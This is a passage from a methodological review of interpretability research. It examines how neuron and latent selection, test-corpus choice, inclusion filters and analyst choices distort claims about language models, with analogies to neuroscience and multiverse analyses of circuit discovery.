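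The classifier still detected hallucinations. The team measured this by AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Gemma it was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web searches. The team then ran three checks on the neurons selected in Gemma. They looked for unselected neurons whose correlation with a selected neuron was above 0.7 or below -0.7. They repeated the search on five random resamples of the training data and measured the overlap between selections as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either selection. Finally, they trained a classifier with a different penalty, L2, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, and checked whether it gave the same neurons the most weight.

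| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close correlate left out | Overlap between resamples | Also ranked top with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were closely correlated with a neuron outside the selection. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them, and which one it keeps depends on chance differences in the training data. For selections of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the neurons are the same, and 0.69 means about 82%. These figures probably overstate how stable the selection is, because resamples of one dataset share many examples.

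The selections also changed with the topic. Those for biomedical questions and web searches shared no neurons. Yet the web-search classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical answers, so different neurons must carry much of the same signal. The selections for trivia and biomedical questions did share four neurons, far more than chance would produce.

The steering evidence is weaker than the detection evidence. Suppressing nine selected neurons in Gemma lowered its trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones, but their significance test compares suppression with no intervention, so it doesn't establish that difference. Gao and colleagues had reported larger effects on behaviour that this experiment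 did not measure, such as accepting false premises.

Cavus and colleagues say that their results refine the original claim without refuting it, which seems fair. The model does represent something related to hallucination, and a few neurons are enough to detect it, but the list of neurons would change from one run to the next. Knockoff tests, which add synthetic decoys to the search, check such a list more formally.

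In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) hid the test texts from the AI agents that searched for latents. They asked ten agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or tax filings, among 131,072 latents for a layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agents compared candidates using texts they wrote themselves. The team then scored how well each chosen latent separated test texts about the concept from other test texts, from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The best agent averaged 92.9, and reference latents chosen by human experts averaged 98.9.

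So a wide search can produce selections that hold up on unseen text, though some failures don't show in the average. For Portuguese, three agents chose latents that did not fire on an ordinary sentence about rain but fired on an English warranty statement. The gap was much larger for steering, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' latents 57.8. Some of the experts' latents came from public collections made for steering, which may have widened the gap.

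### Fresh text with the same bias

New text and larger corpora guard against chance patterns in the search data, but neither helps if the new text comes from the same narrow range of activations as the text that suggested the unit's name.

Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens. The concept is present in 98 of the 100 strongest cases and in half of the other 9,900. Precision depends on all of them:

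$$\text{precision} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k = 0.01 \times 0.98 + 0.99 \times 0.50 \approx 0.50$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the latent's activations that fall in range $k$, and $p_k$ is how often the concept is present in that range. A researcher who names the latent from 50 of its 100 strongest activations and tests the name on the other 50 will measure a precision of about 98%. The test is statistically valid, but it estimates $p_k$ for the top range only. Using a corpus a hundred times larger would give the same estimate with a smaller margin of error. The formula doesn't include recall, because a latent's misses occur where its activation is zero.

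In practice the drop below the top range is often milder than in this example. Paulo and Belrose tested 56 latents from a small model by showing people five passages, four of which activated a latent to a similar degree, and asking them to find the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Weaker activations are harder to interpret but far from random. The participants were the researchers themselves, although they did not know which activation range they were seeing.

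Huang and colleagues tested descriptions on a wider range of text. They had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and write a sentence using each one. They also searched a large corpus for text on any topic that made the neuron fire. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. These tests produced the low precision and recall given earlier, even though all 300 neurons came from the best-scoring 0.6% of the 300,000.

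Within this group, the original score did not predict performance on the wider test (a correlation of −0.1). All the scores were at least 0.8, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation, so the scores may still separate good descriptions from terrible ones. Some of the 300 presumably scored well by luck, but the poor results can be explained without it, because the ten texts behind each score rarely included weak activations or near misses.

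The descriptions also did little to help find neurons that affect behaviour. On most tasks, intervening on the neurons whose descriptions best fitted a concept changed the model's answers no more than intervening on random neurons. Choosing neurons by how well their activations tracked the concept worked much better. That comparison is slightly unfair, because Huang and colleagues measured the tracking on the test inputs.

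Feature absorption, which kept the "starts with S" latent from firing on "short", is a systematic form of the same problem. Chanin and colleagues found the gap because they chose test words by their spelling, regardless of whether the latent fired. They also trained a classifier for each first letter on 80% of the words, picked the latent whose direction was most similar to the classifier's, and tested that latent on the remaining 20%. The S latent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of a possible 1.

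Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they examined, including hundreds of public ones. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly takes over. They also found that SAEs with few active latents per token tend to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with many active latents tend to have the reverse. Comparing SAEs by precision alone will therefore favour those with low recall.

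The choice of corpus can restrict the test in a similar way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked whole sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have had a tidy interpretation, and testing it on more sentences from the same dataset would probably have confirmed it.

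Other neurons gave similar results. The team annotated lists of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random. For randomly chosen neurons, both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-activating lists, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. But the patterns varied across the four datasets, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their top-activating lists.

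Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a topic. The activation level that counts as "top" also differs between datasets. When the team compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped only 38% of the time.

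Some of the meaning carried over between datasets. The team tracked how often words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. In about 6% of neuron–word pairs, the word's frequency either rose steadily in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences or fell steadily in both. That is around twice the rate expected if the trends in the two datasets were unrelated. The study is about neurons in one old model, and SAE latents may be more consistent, but its advice to test an interpretation on several datasets is easy to follow.

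### Checks that close the gap

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a good example for the description pipeline by using separate articles for describing latents and for testing the descriptions, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. The describing model receives up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Each quarter contains the same number of activations, so sampling them equally represents weak activations in proportion to how often they occur. The test uses up to 50 activating examples from across the range and 50 random inactive ones. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's.

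The test also includes harder examples, in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction fires. These can expose a description that is too broad, and might catch some cases of absorption. They might not catch "short", because the latent that fires instead has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). The surest way to measure recall is to collect examples of the concept without looking at the latent.

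Testing a latent's precision requires examples that look like instances of the concept but aren't. In the study by Tan and colleagues, an agent looking for a latent for cats found one that fired strongly on sentences about cats. But when the agent tested "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", the latent fired on those too. It was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it. The usual controls are unrelated sentences, which probably would not have revealed this.

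A latent's measured precision also depends on how often the concept appears in the test. Many tests include about as many examples with the concept as without it, as the hallucination tests did. Suppose a latent fires on every text that contains a concept and on 1% of the texts that don't. In a balanced test, its precision is 99%. But if only one ordinary text in a thousand contains the concept, then in 100,000 ordinary texts the latent will fire correctly on 100 and wrongly on 999, so its precision will be 9%. A balanced test can still measure the 1% error rate if it has enough examples without the concept, and researchers can then use that rate and the concept's frequency in ordinary text to calculate the precision there.

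## Which parts of a model do researchers examine, and which do they leave out?

Testing a unit on fresh text shows whether that unit matches its name, but gives no information about the units nobody chose. Researchers tend to look for concepts that already have a name and a dataset, use prompts where their tools work, and pick units that fire strongly. These habits can make a model look tidier than it is, though in one famous case the choice of example may have made a model look messier.

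### Named concepts and convenient prompts

A search that starts from a concept needs labelled examples, which is one reason so many studies are about trivia answers, first letters and languages. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, describes a common version for image models, in which researchers collect images labelled with many concepts and measure how closely each neuron's activity follows each label. The survey points out that the variety of the examples and the quality of the labels limit every method of this kind. If the labels include "wheel" and "car" but nothing for the curved gap between a wheel and the bodywork, researchers will probably classify a neuron that detects the gap as a mediocre wheel detector.

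Researchers who start from the unit don't need a list of labels, but they still have to choose some text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported that short descriptions can predict when the neurons of a modern language model fire. In a pseudonymous reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents the result came from and proposed tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. Such texts are rare in an ordinary corpus, but a model is most likely to behave unexpectedly on them. The reply identifies a gap in the testing but reports no experiments, so it does not show that the descriptions fail on these texts.

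Some researchers say how often their method fails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the latents that influenced one another while a model produced a particular answer, to explain behaviors such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme. They wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. At that rate, researchers would need to try about forty prompts to get ten successful case studies, and readers would never see the other thirty.

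The disclosure is valuable because it lets readers compare the successes with the total number of attempts. The figure of a quarter is hard to generalize, though, because the team chose the prompts, which may not represent ordinary conversations, and judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying". A failure may also reflect a limitation of the tool, since the model could have a simple mechanism that the graph doesn't capture.

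### What an average effect can hide

The choice of prompts matters for causal tests too. Researchers usually switch a unit off on a whole set of prompts and report the average change in the model's output. If a share $w$ of the prompts is of one type and the rest of another, the average is

$$\bar\Delta = w\,\Delta_1 + (1-w)\,\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the effects on each type. A positive average is compatible with no effect at all on one of them.

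The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example from a standard test of how models keep track of names. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Tom and Anna met at the café, and Tom handed a letter to" with "Anna". Other prompts put Anna first. The note's author and Jacob Drori found a latent that seemed important for the task as a whole. They then looked at where it was active and found that it mattered only if the repeated name came first, as in the example above.

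Suppose switching this latent off lowers the model's preference for the right name by 2 points in that order and by 0 in the other. The average effect is 1 if the prompts are split equally between the two orders, 1.8 if nine in ten use the first order, and 0.2 if only one in ten does. These averages differ only because the mix of prompts changes, since the latent is the same each time.

The note's second example is steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect grew smoothly, but a sizeable fraction of the individual questions moved in the opposite direction. The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. High variance shows that an effect is uneven but doesn't explain why, and searching for a subset of prompts on which the effect looks uniform would be a new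 form of selection. The author compares this to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

### Simple features take up more room

A researcher with no particular concept in mind might look for the largest patterns in a model's activations, but this also favours some features over others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know which features the network must compute.

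One network learned to report two independent properties of a string of ones and zeros. The easy property was linear, meaning that it can be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network reported both correctly on every held-out example, and its final step handled them in the same way. Yet in the layer just before that step, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

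The imbalance affected several common analyses:

- Most individual units responded to the easy feature. Even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one, so a person naming units one by one could overlook the hard feature.
- Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first few directions separated inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one.
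- Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether they treat the same inputs as alike. By this measure, the network that computed both features closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature and looked very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

The gap arises partly because networks learn simple features first, and features learned earlier account for more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also represent a nonlinear feature in several working but non-equivalent ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the architecture behind language models, and a similar advantage for features common in the training data.

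The same reasoning should apply to SAEs, because their training penalises reconstruction error. A latent for a hard feature that explains 5% of the variance can reduce this penalty only a tenth as much as a latent for one that explains 50%. An SAE with too few latents to represent every feature is therefore more likely to omit the hard one, even if the model depends on both equally.

### The cherry-picking charge

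A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, popularised the idea with a few circuits from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Critics called these examples cherry-picked. A network that size contains an enormous number of possible groups of neurons, and anyone who looks through enough of them will find a few whose connections seem to make sense.

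Räuker and colleagues note in their survey that researchers can often delete most of a network's weights, and some of its neurons, with little loss of performance. So a neuron with a neat interpretation may be one that the network hardly needs. They call the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and ask for more benchmarks and more work on finding faults in real systems.

Defenders of the early work reply that a hypothesis or existence claim needs only one good example. They are right if the example is sound and nobody takes it as a sign of how common such cases are. With superposition, the field may have relied on an unsound example of disorder and also taken it as a sign of how common disorder is.

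### The car in the dog neurons

*Zoom In* used one of its circuits to introduce what it called superposition. In that circuit, neurons for cars seemed to feed into neurons for dogs. Cars and dogs have little in common, so Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

In October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was the only circuit of its kind the pair had shown and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no second published example. He also thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. Their original reading required the network to put the car feature into the dog neurons and later extract it, but they had evidence only for the first step.

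Cammarata has also changed his mind about a neuron in the same network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now attributes its behaviour to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He thinks most other apparent cases come from neurons that start by detecting one thing and later detect related things too. He describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could easily mistake its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary mixture.

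If Cammarata is right, selection made networks look more disordered than they are. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is memorable, and researchers writing about puzzling neurons have no reason to include one that detects only cats. Striking examples can shape research for years, and by his account these helped persuade the field that it had to untangle networks with tools such as SAEs before studying them.

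But the case for superposition never depended on this circuit alone. Researchers have produced superposition in toy networks by giving them more features to represent than they have neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also lists three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In one of them, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore weak evidence for superposition to begin with, so explaining it differently does little to weaken the case.

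### Objections to the new reading

The summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting includes three critical responses to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

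inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, has data on that last point. This group tested 23 open models, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. They measured how many neurons a model needs if its loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a single clear job, a complete account of one prediction would involve a very large number of them.

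The same study found a selection effect in mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their neurons into groups called experts and use a router to send each token to only a few experts. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. If a router sends an expert only numbers, every neuron in that expert will seem selective for numbers. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and the result may not apply there because routing in that model depends much less on the identity of the token.

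Other work partly supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to a model's output as well as by what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix software with scripture if judged only by its inputs, but it adds the same name each time. Examining only a neuron's inputs or only its outputs can therefore make it look disordered. The 1% figure covers only concepts added at the same moment, so it doesn't rule out neurons that serve different functions on different occasions.

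What researchers find may also depend on which part of the network they examine. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where it is most needed, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers who train SAEs on the residual stream and researchers who read neurons directly could both be describing their part of the model correctly.

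Cammarata's account of the original circuit deserves considerable trust because he helped find it and is correcting his own work. His replacement theory has less evidence behind it. He calls it a working hypothesis and presents his figures as preliminary, including an estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in one language model have one main function. One of his checks guards against choosing convenient examples. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they were growing into reasonable, neighbouring territory, though he decided what counted as neighbouring.

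### Neurons that electrodes miss

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk accompanying a 2004 chapter with David Field, Olshausen argued that decades of recordings had covered an unrepresentative set of neurons. Researchers lowered an electrode into the tissue and studied the cells they could detect. He estimated that they missed 5–10% of neurons because the cells' electrical signals were too small, another 5–10% because the cells didn't respond to the images shown, and 50–60% because the cells rarely fired. If these groups didn't overlap, recordings would have covered 20–40% of the population. Olshausen allowed for some overlap and called 40% a generous estimate.

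Missing the quiet neurons also distorts the picture of the rest. Olshausen modelled firing rates with an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and high rates increasingly rare. If the true average rate is $\mu$ and researchers detect only neurons that fire faster than a threshold $t$, then

$$\text{share detected} = e^{-t/\mu}, \qquad \text{average rate among those detected} = \mu + t$$

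If neurons fire one spike per second on average and researchers can detect only those that fire faster than that, they detect 37% of the neurons and conclude that the average is two spikes per second. Recording from more neurons in the same way would not correct this overestimate.

Researchers also chose images selectively, mostly using bars, spots and gratings. Some selection is unavoidable, because even a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than $10^{100}$ possible versions. But Olshausen asked whether the textbook division of V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" cells was real or a product of stimulating them with bars. He also thought the pressure to tell a story led scientists to show where a theory fits the data rather than where it fails.

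Interpretability researchers also use thresholds. Tian and colleagues left out most of their initial latents, some for firing too rarely. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations, for a better reason than an electrode's limits. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values, and that their descriptions are also most precise there. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That figure is an average over text, so most of the increase could come from a few unusual kinds of passage. The team also says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

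### Five filters on the same neurons

Five research groups compared areas of the mouse visual cortex and reached conflicting conclusions. Each used its own rule for deciding which neurons were responsive enough to include. In *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties Reported*, Mesa, Waters and de Vries (2021) applied all five rules to fluorescence recordings of activity in the same 16,923 neurons from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public survey of the mouse visual cortex.

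| Rule for including a neuron (simplified) | Kept in the original study | Kept of the 16,923 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response above 10% | 49% | 17.5% |
| Large response on half the trials | 44% | 6.3% |
| Response significantly different from that to a blank screen | 8% | 29.6% |
| Average response above 6%, and reliable | 42% | 7.8% |
| Highest single response above a low threshold | 41% | 94.7% |

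The choice of neurons affected the comparison between brain areas. Some of the original studies had found that the flicker speed that produces the strongest response is higher for neurons in an area called PM than for those in V1, and others had found the reverse. Mesa and colleagues could get both results from one dataset, with V1 averaging higher among the most reliable neurons and PM averaging higher among the least reliable. Selectivity for the orientation of a pattern changed much less. The original studies also differed in anaesthesia, fluorescent dyes and the patterns they showed, so Mesa and colleagues don't attribute the whole disagreement to the inclusion rules.

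They then checked whether cross-validation would help. One of their measures was direction selectivity, which compares a neuron's response to its preferred direction of movement with its response to the opposite direction:

$$\text{DSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{null}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{null}}}$$

A neuron that responds weakly once to movement in one direction and never to the opposite direction gets a perfect score of 1. This is circular, because the same noise determines both the preferred direction and the measured response to it. Mesa and colleagues therefore chose the preferred direction from a random half of the trials and calculated the score from the other half, repeating this 50 times with different splits. The scores of the noisiest neurons fell sharply, as they should. But the average scores still changed with the share of neurons included, much as before.

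Cross-validation could not have removed this effect. Let $m$ be the true value of some property for each unit, and let $s$ be 1 for units that pass the filter and 0 for the others. Then

$$E[m \mid s=1] - E[m] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, m)}{P(s=1)}$$

The left side of the formula is the error from treating the selected units as typical. It depends on how strongly the filter is related to the property and how many units pass. The number of trials or texts doesn't appear because the formula assumes perfect measurement of every unit.

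Generalizing from filtered latents to the whole dictionary can produce a large error. Suppose 20% of the latents in a dictionary are clean, and a filter for activity keeps 60% of the clean latents and 10% of the others. The filter then keeps 20% of the dictionary, and 60% of the latents it keeps are clean. A researcher who tests those latents on fresh text, without any circularity, will correctly find that 60% are clean, but that is three times the share in the whole dictionary.

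Mesa and colleagues suggest that researchers show how their results change as the rule for selecting neurons becomes stricter. They don't propose a single rule because a threshold that suits one fluorescent dye may not suit another. Ideally, they write, the rule would reflect how much each neuron's signals influence later brain areas, but nobody knows this for the mouse cortex. Researchers can estimate the equivalent in a language model by switching units off, including those their filter would discard.

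## How far do findings depend on the analyst's choices?

In the mouse study, changing only the rule for including neurons reversed a comparison between two brain areas. Researchers who interpret a language model have similar freedom, since they choose the prompts and the cut-off for calling a component important, among other things. A complete set of defensible analysis choices is called a specification.

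### Flexible analysis and the multiverse

In 2011 the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued that undisclosed flexibility in analysis lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. Suppose an effect doesn't exist and a test has a 5% chance of a false positive. A researcher who runs ten independent versions of the test has a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance of getting at least one positive result. Versions run on the same data aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but readers can't correct for the other nine tests unless they know about them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability to psychology during its replication crisis, when such practices turned out to have produced many false positives.

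One remedy is to run all the defensible analyses and report all the results. Steegen and colleagues proposed this in 2016 and called it multiverse analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues later added the specification curve, a plot that sorts all the results and shows below each one the choices that produced it. If the whole curve lies on one side of zero, the direction of the finding doesn't depend on those choices. If the curve crosses zero, readers can see which choices change the direction.

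The best-known demonstration in neuroscience used different teams of analysts instead of a grid of settings. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gambles (*fMRI data of mixed gambles*). Each team tested nine yes/no hypotheses about whether a specific brain region was significantly active in relation to some feature of the task (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*).

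*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the project, reports that 84% of teams answered yes for one hypothesis and about 6% did for each of three others. For the remaining five, between a fifth and two fifths answered yes, so a reader's impression would have depended heavily on which team wrote the paper. The commentary adds that the yes/no format caused some of the disagreement. Two teams with nearly the same estimate give opposite answers if the significance threshold falls between their estimates.

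Analysts don't always disagree this much. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, at least 80% of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset from fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull.

### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

The closest equivalent in interpretability is about circuits. A circuit-discovery program treats a model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another. It estimates how much each edge matters by replacing the signal along it, for example with the signal from an altered prompt, and keeps the edges that matter most.

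In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same program on the same model would reach the same conclusion. The practical motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, whose graph has 32,491 edges, on the task described earlier, in which the model has to work out which of two people received a letter.

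In a preregistered analysis, Mahale combined seven ways of scoring edges, seven ways of replacing a signal, four ways of altering the prompt, four measures of circuit performance, three thresholds, two prompt templates and five random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Some replacement methods don't use an altered prompt, so there were 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One way of scoring edges crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

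A fixed piece of code turned each circuit into a short statement with two parts. One part named the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late), and the other said how widely the circuit spreads across the model's components (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

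$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that give statement $c$. Suppose ten specifications produce "early" five times, "late" three times and "middle" twice. Of the $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs, $5 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 28$ agree and 62 disagree, so the flip rate is $62/90$, or 69%. For the 70 brain-imaging teams, the same formula gives a flip rate of 47% for the hypothesis where 37% of teams said yes, and 11% for one where 6% did. The maximum flip rate rises with the number of possible answers. It is about 50% for a yes/no question and 89% for the nine statements that Mahale's circuits produced.

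The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of specifications, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers performs the task. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does. These conclusions contradict each other, though both are about the same model and task. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. The mean was 14%, about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of 200 edges.

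### Which choices matter

Fixing any one setting would still leave a high flip rate. The rate would fall to 59.4% if everyone used the same performance measure, but only to 70.1% if they agreed on how to replace signals. Agreeing on the random seed would hardly change it.

Circuit size mattered more. The threshold rule determines it, so the analyst doesn't set it directly, but it ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges across specifications. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same size, and the table gives the flip rates for some of these sizes.

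| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, so discovery does find something about the model. The random circuits are parts of a trained model, which makes this a different control from running the method on a network with random weights. Without the adjustment for size, the discovered circuits had looked less stable than the random ones (73% against 68%), because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component of GPT-2 small and can produce only one statement.

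The same limitation affects the adjusted figures. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, all the discovered circuits also gave the same statement, so no pair could differ. Excluding these pairs raises the flip rates to about 45% and 70%. Of the remaining pairs, 87% are of 10-edge circuits, so the finding that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones mostly concerns very small circuits.

Mahale studied one model and one task, and says the effect of scale is unknown. As of August 2026, a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, had a preregistered plan but no results. The specifications that survived were also unbalanced, since 52% used the same performance measure, compared with 25% in the original design.

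A more basic objection to any multiverse analysis is that it treats all its specifications as correct. An option can appear in published software without being a good one. If experts would reject half of Mahale's specifications, the flip rate among the rest could be much lower or no lower.

### Too little data, or too many right answers

Two specifications can disagree because the measurements are noisy, which better methods could fix. They can also disagree because several explanations fit the model equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and no amount of data would resolve it.

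Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that the same network can have many explanations, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 such readings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

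In these toy networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it further. Language models learn far more than four things, so the toy networks may exaggerate the problem, but nobody can count every explanation in a language model to check. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that language models can also support one task with several circuits that overlap little. Even an explanation with only three edges had no edge that was uniquely essential.

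Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They made 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran the circuit-discovery program on each. Across the models and three tasks, a pair of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56% of their edges. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 80%.

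Part of the instability comes from variation in each edge's effect between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was around half its mean. Computing exact effects takes too long for most purposes, so researchers usually use a fast approximation, whose standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A cut-off then turns small differences in these noisy averages into different circuits.

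Changing the settings had larger effects. The team tried seven configurations on a task in which Llama must complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. Six configurations gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts, so the usual measure of quality could not separate them. One of the six was the most typical circuit, and the other five overlapped with it by 9% to 57%. Non-identifiability would produce this pattern, but Méloux and colleagues point out that noise could too. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resamples.

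Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the pragmatic view that a good explanation is one that lets people predict and control the model, and that several can do so at once. This seems reasonable if the claim is that *a* circuit is enough for a task, but it is a poor defence of the claim that a circuit is *the* circuit, or that a behaviour happens in the early layers.

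### Many circuits, one mechanism

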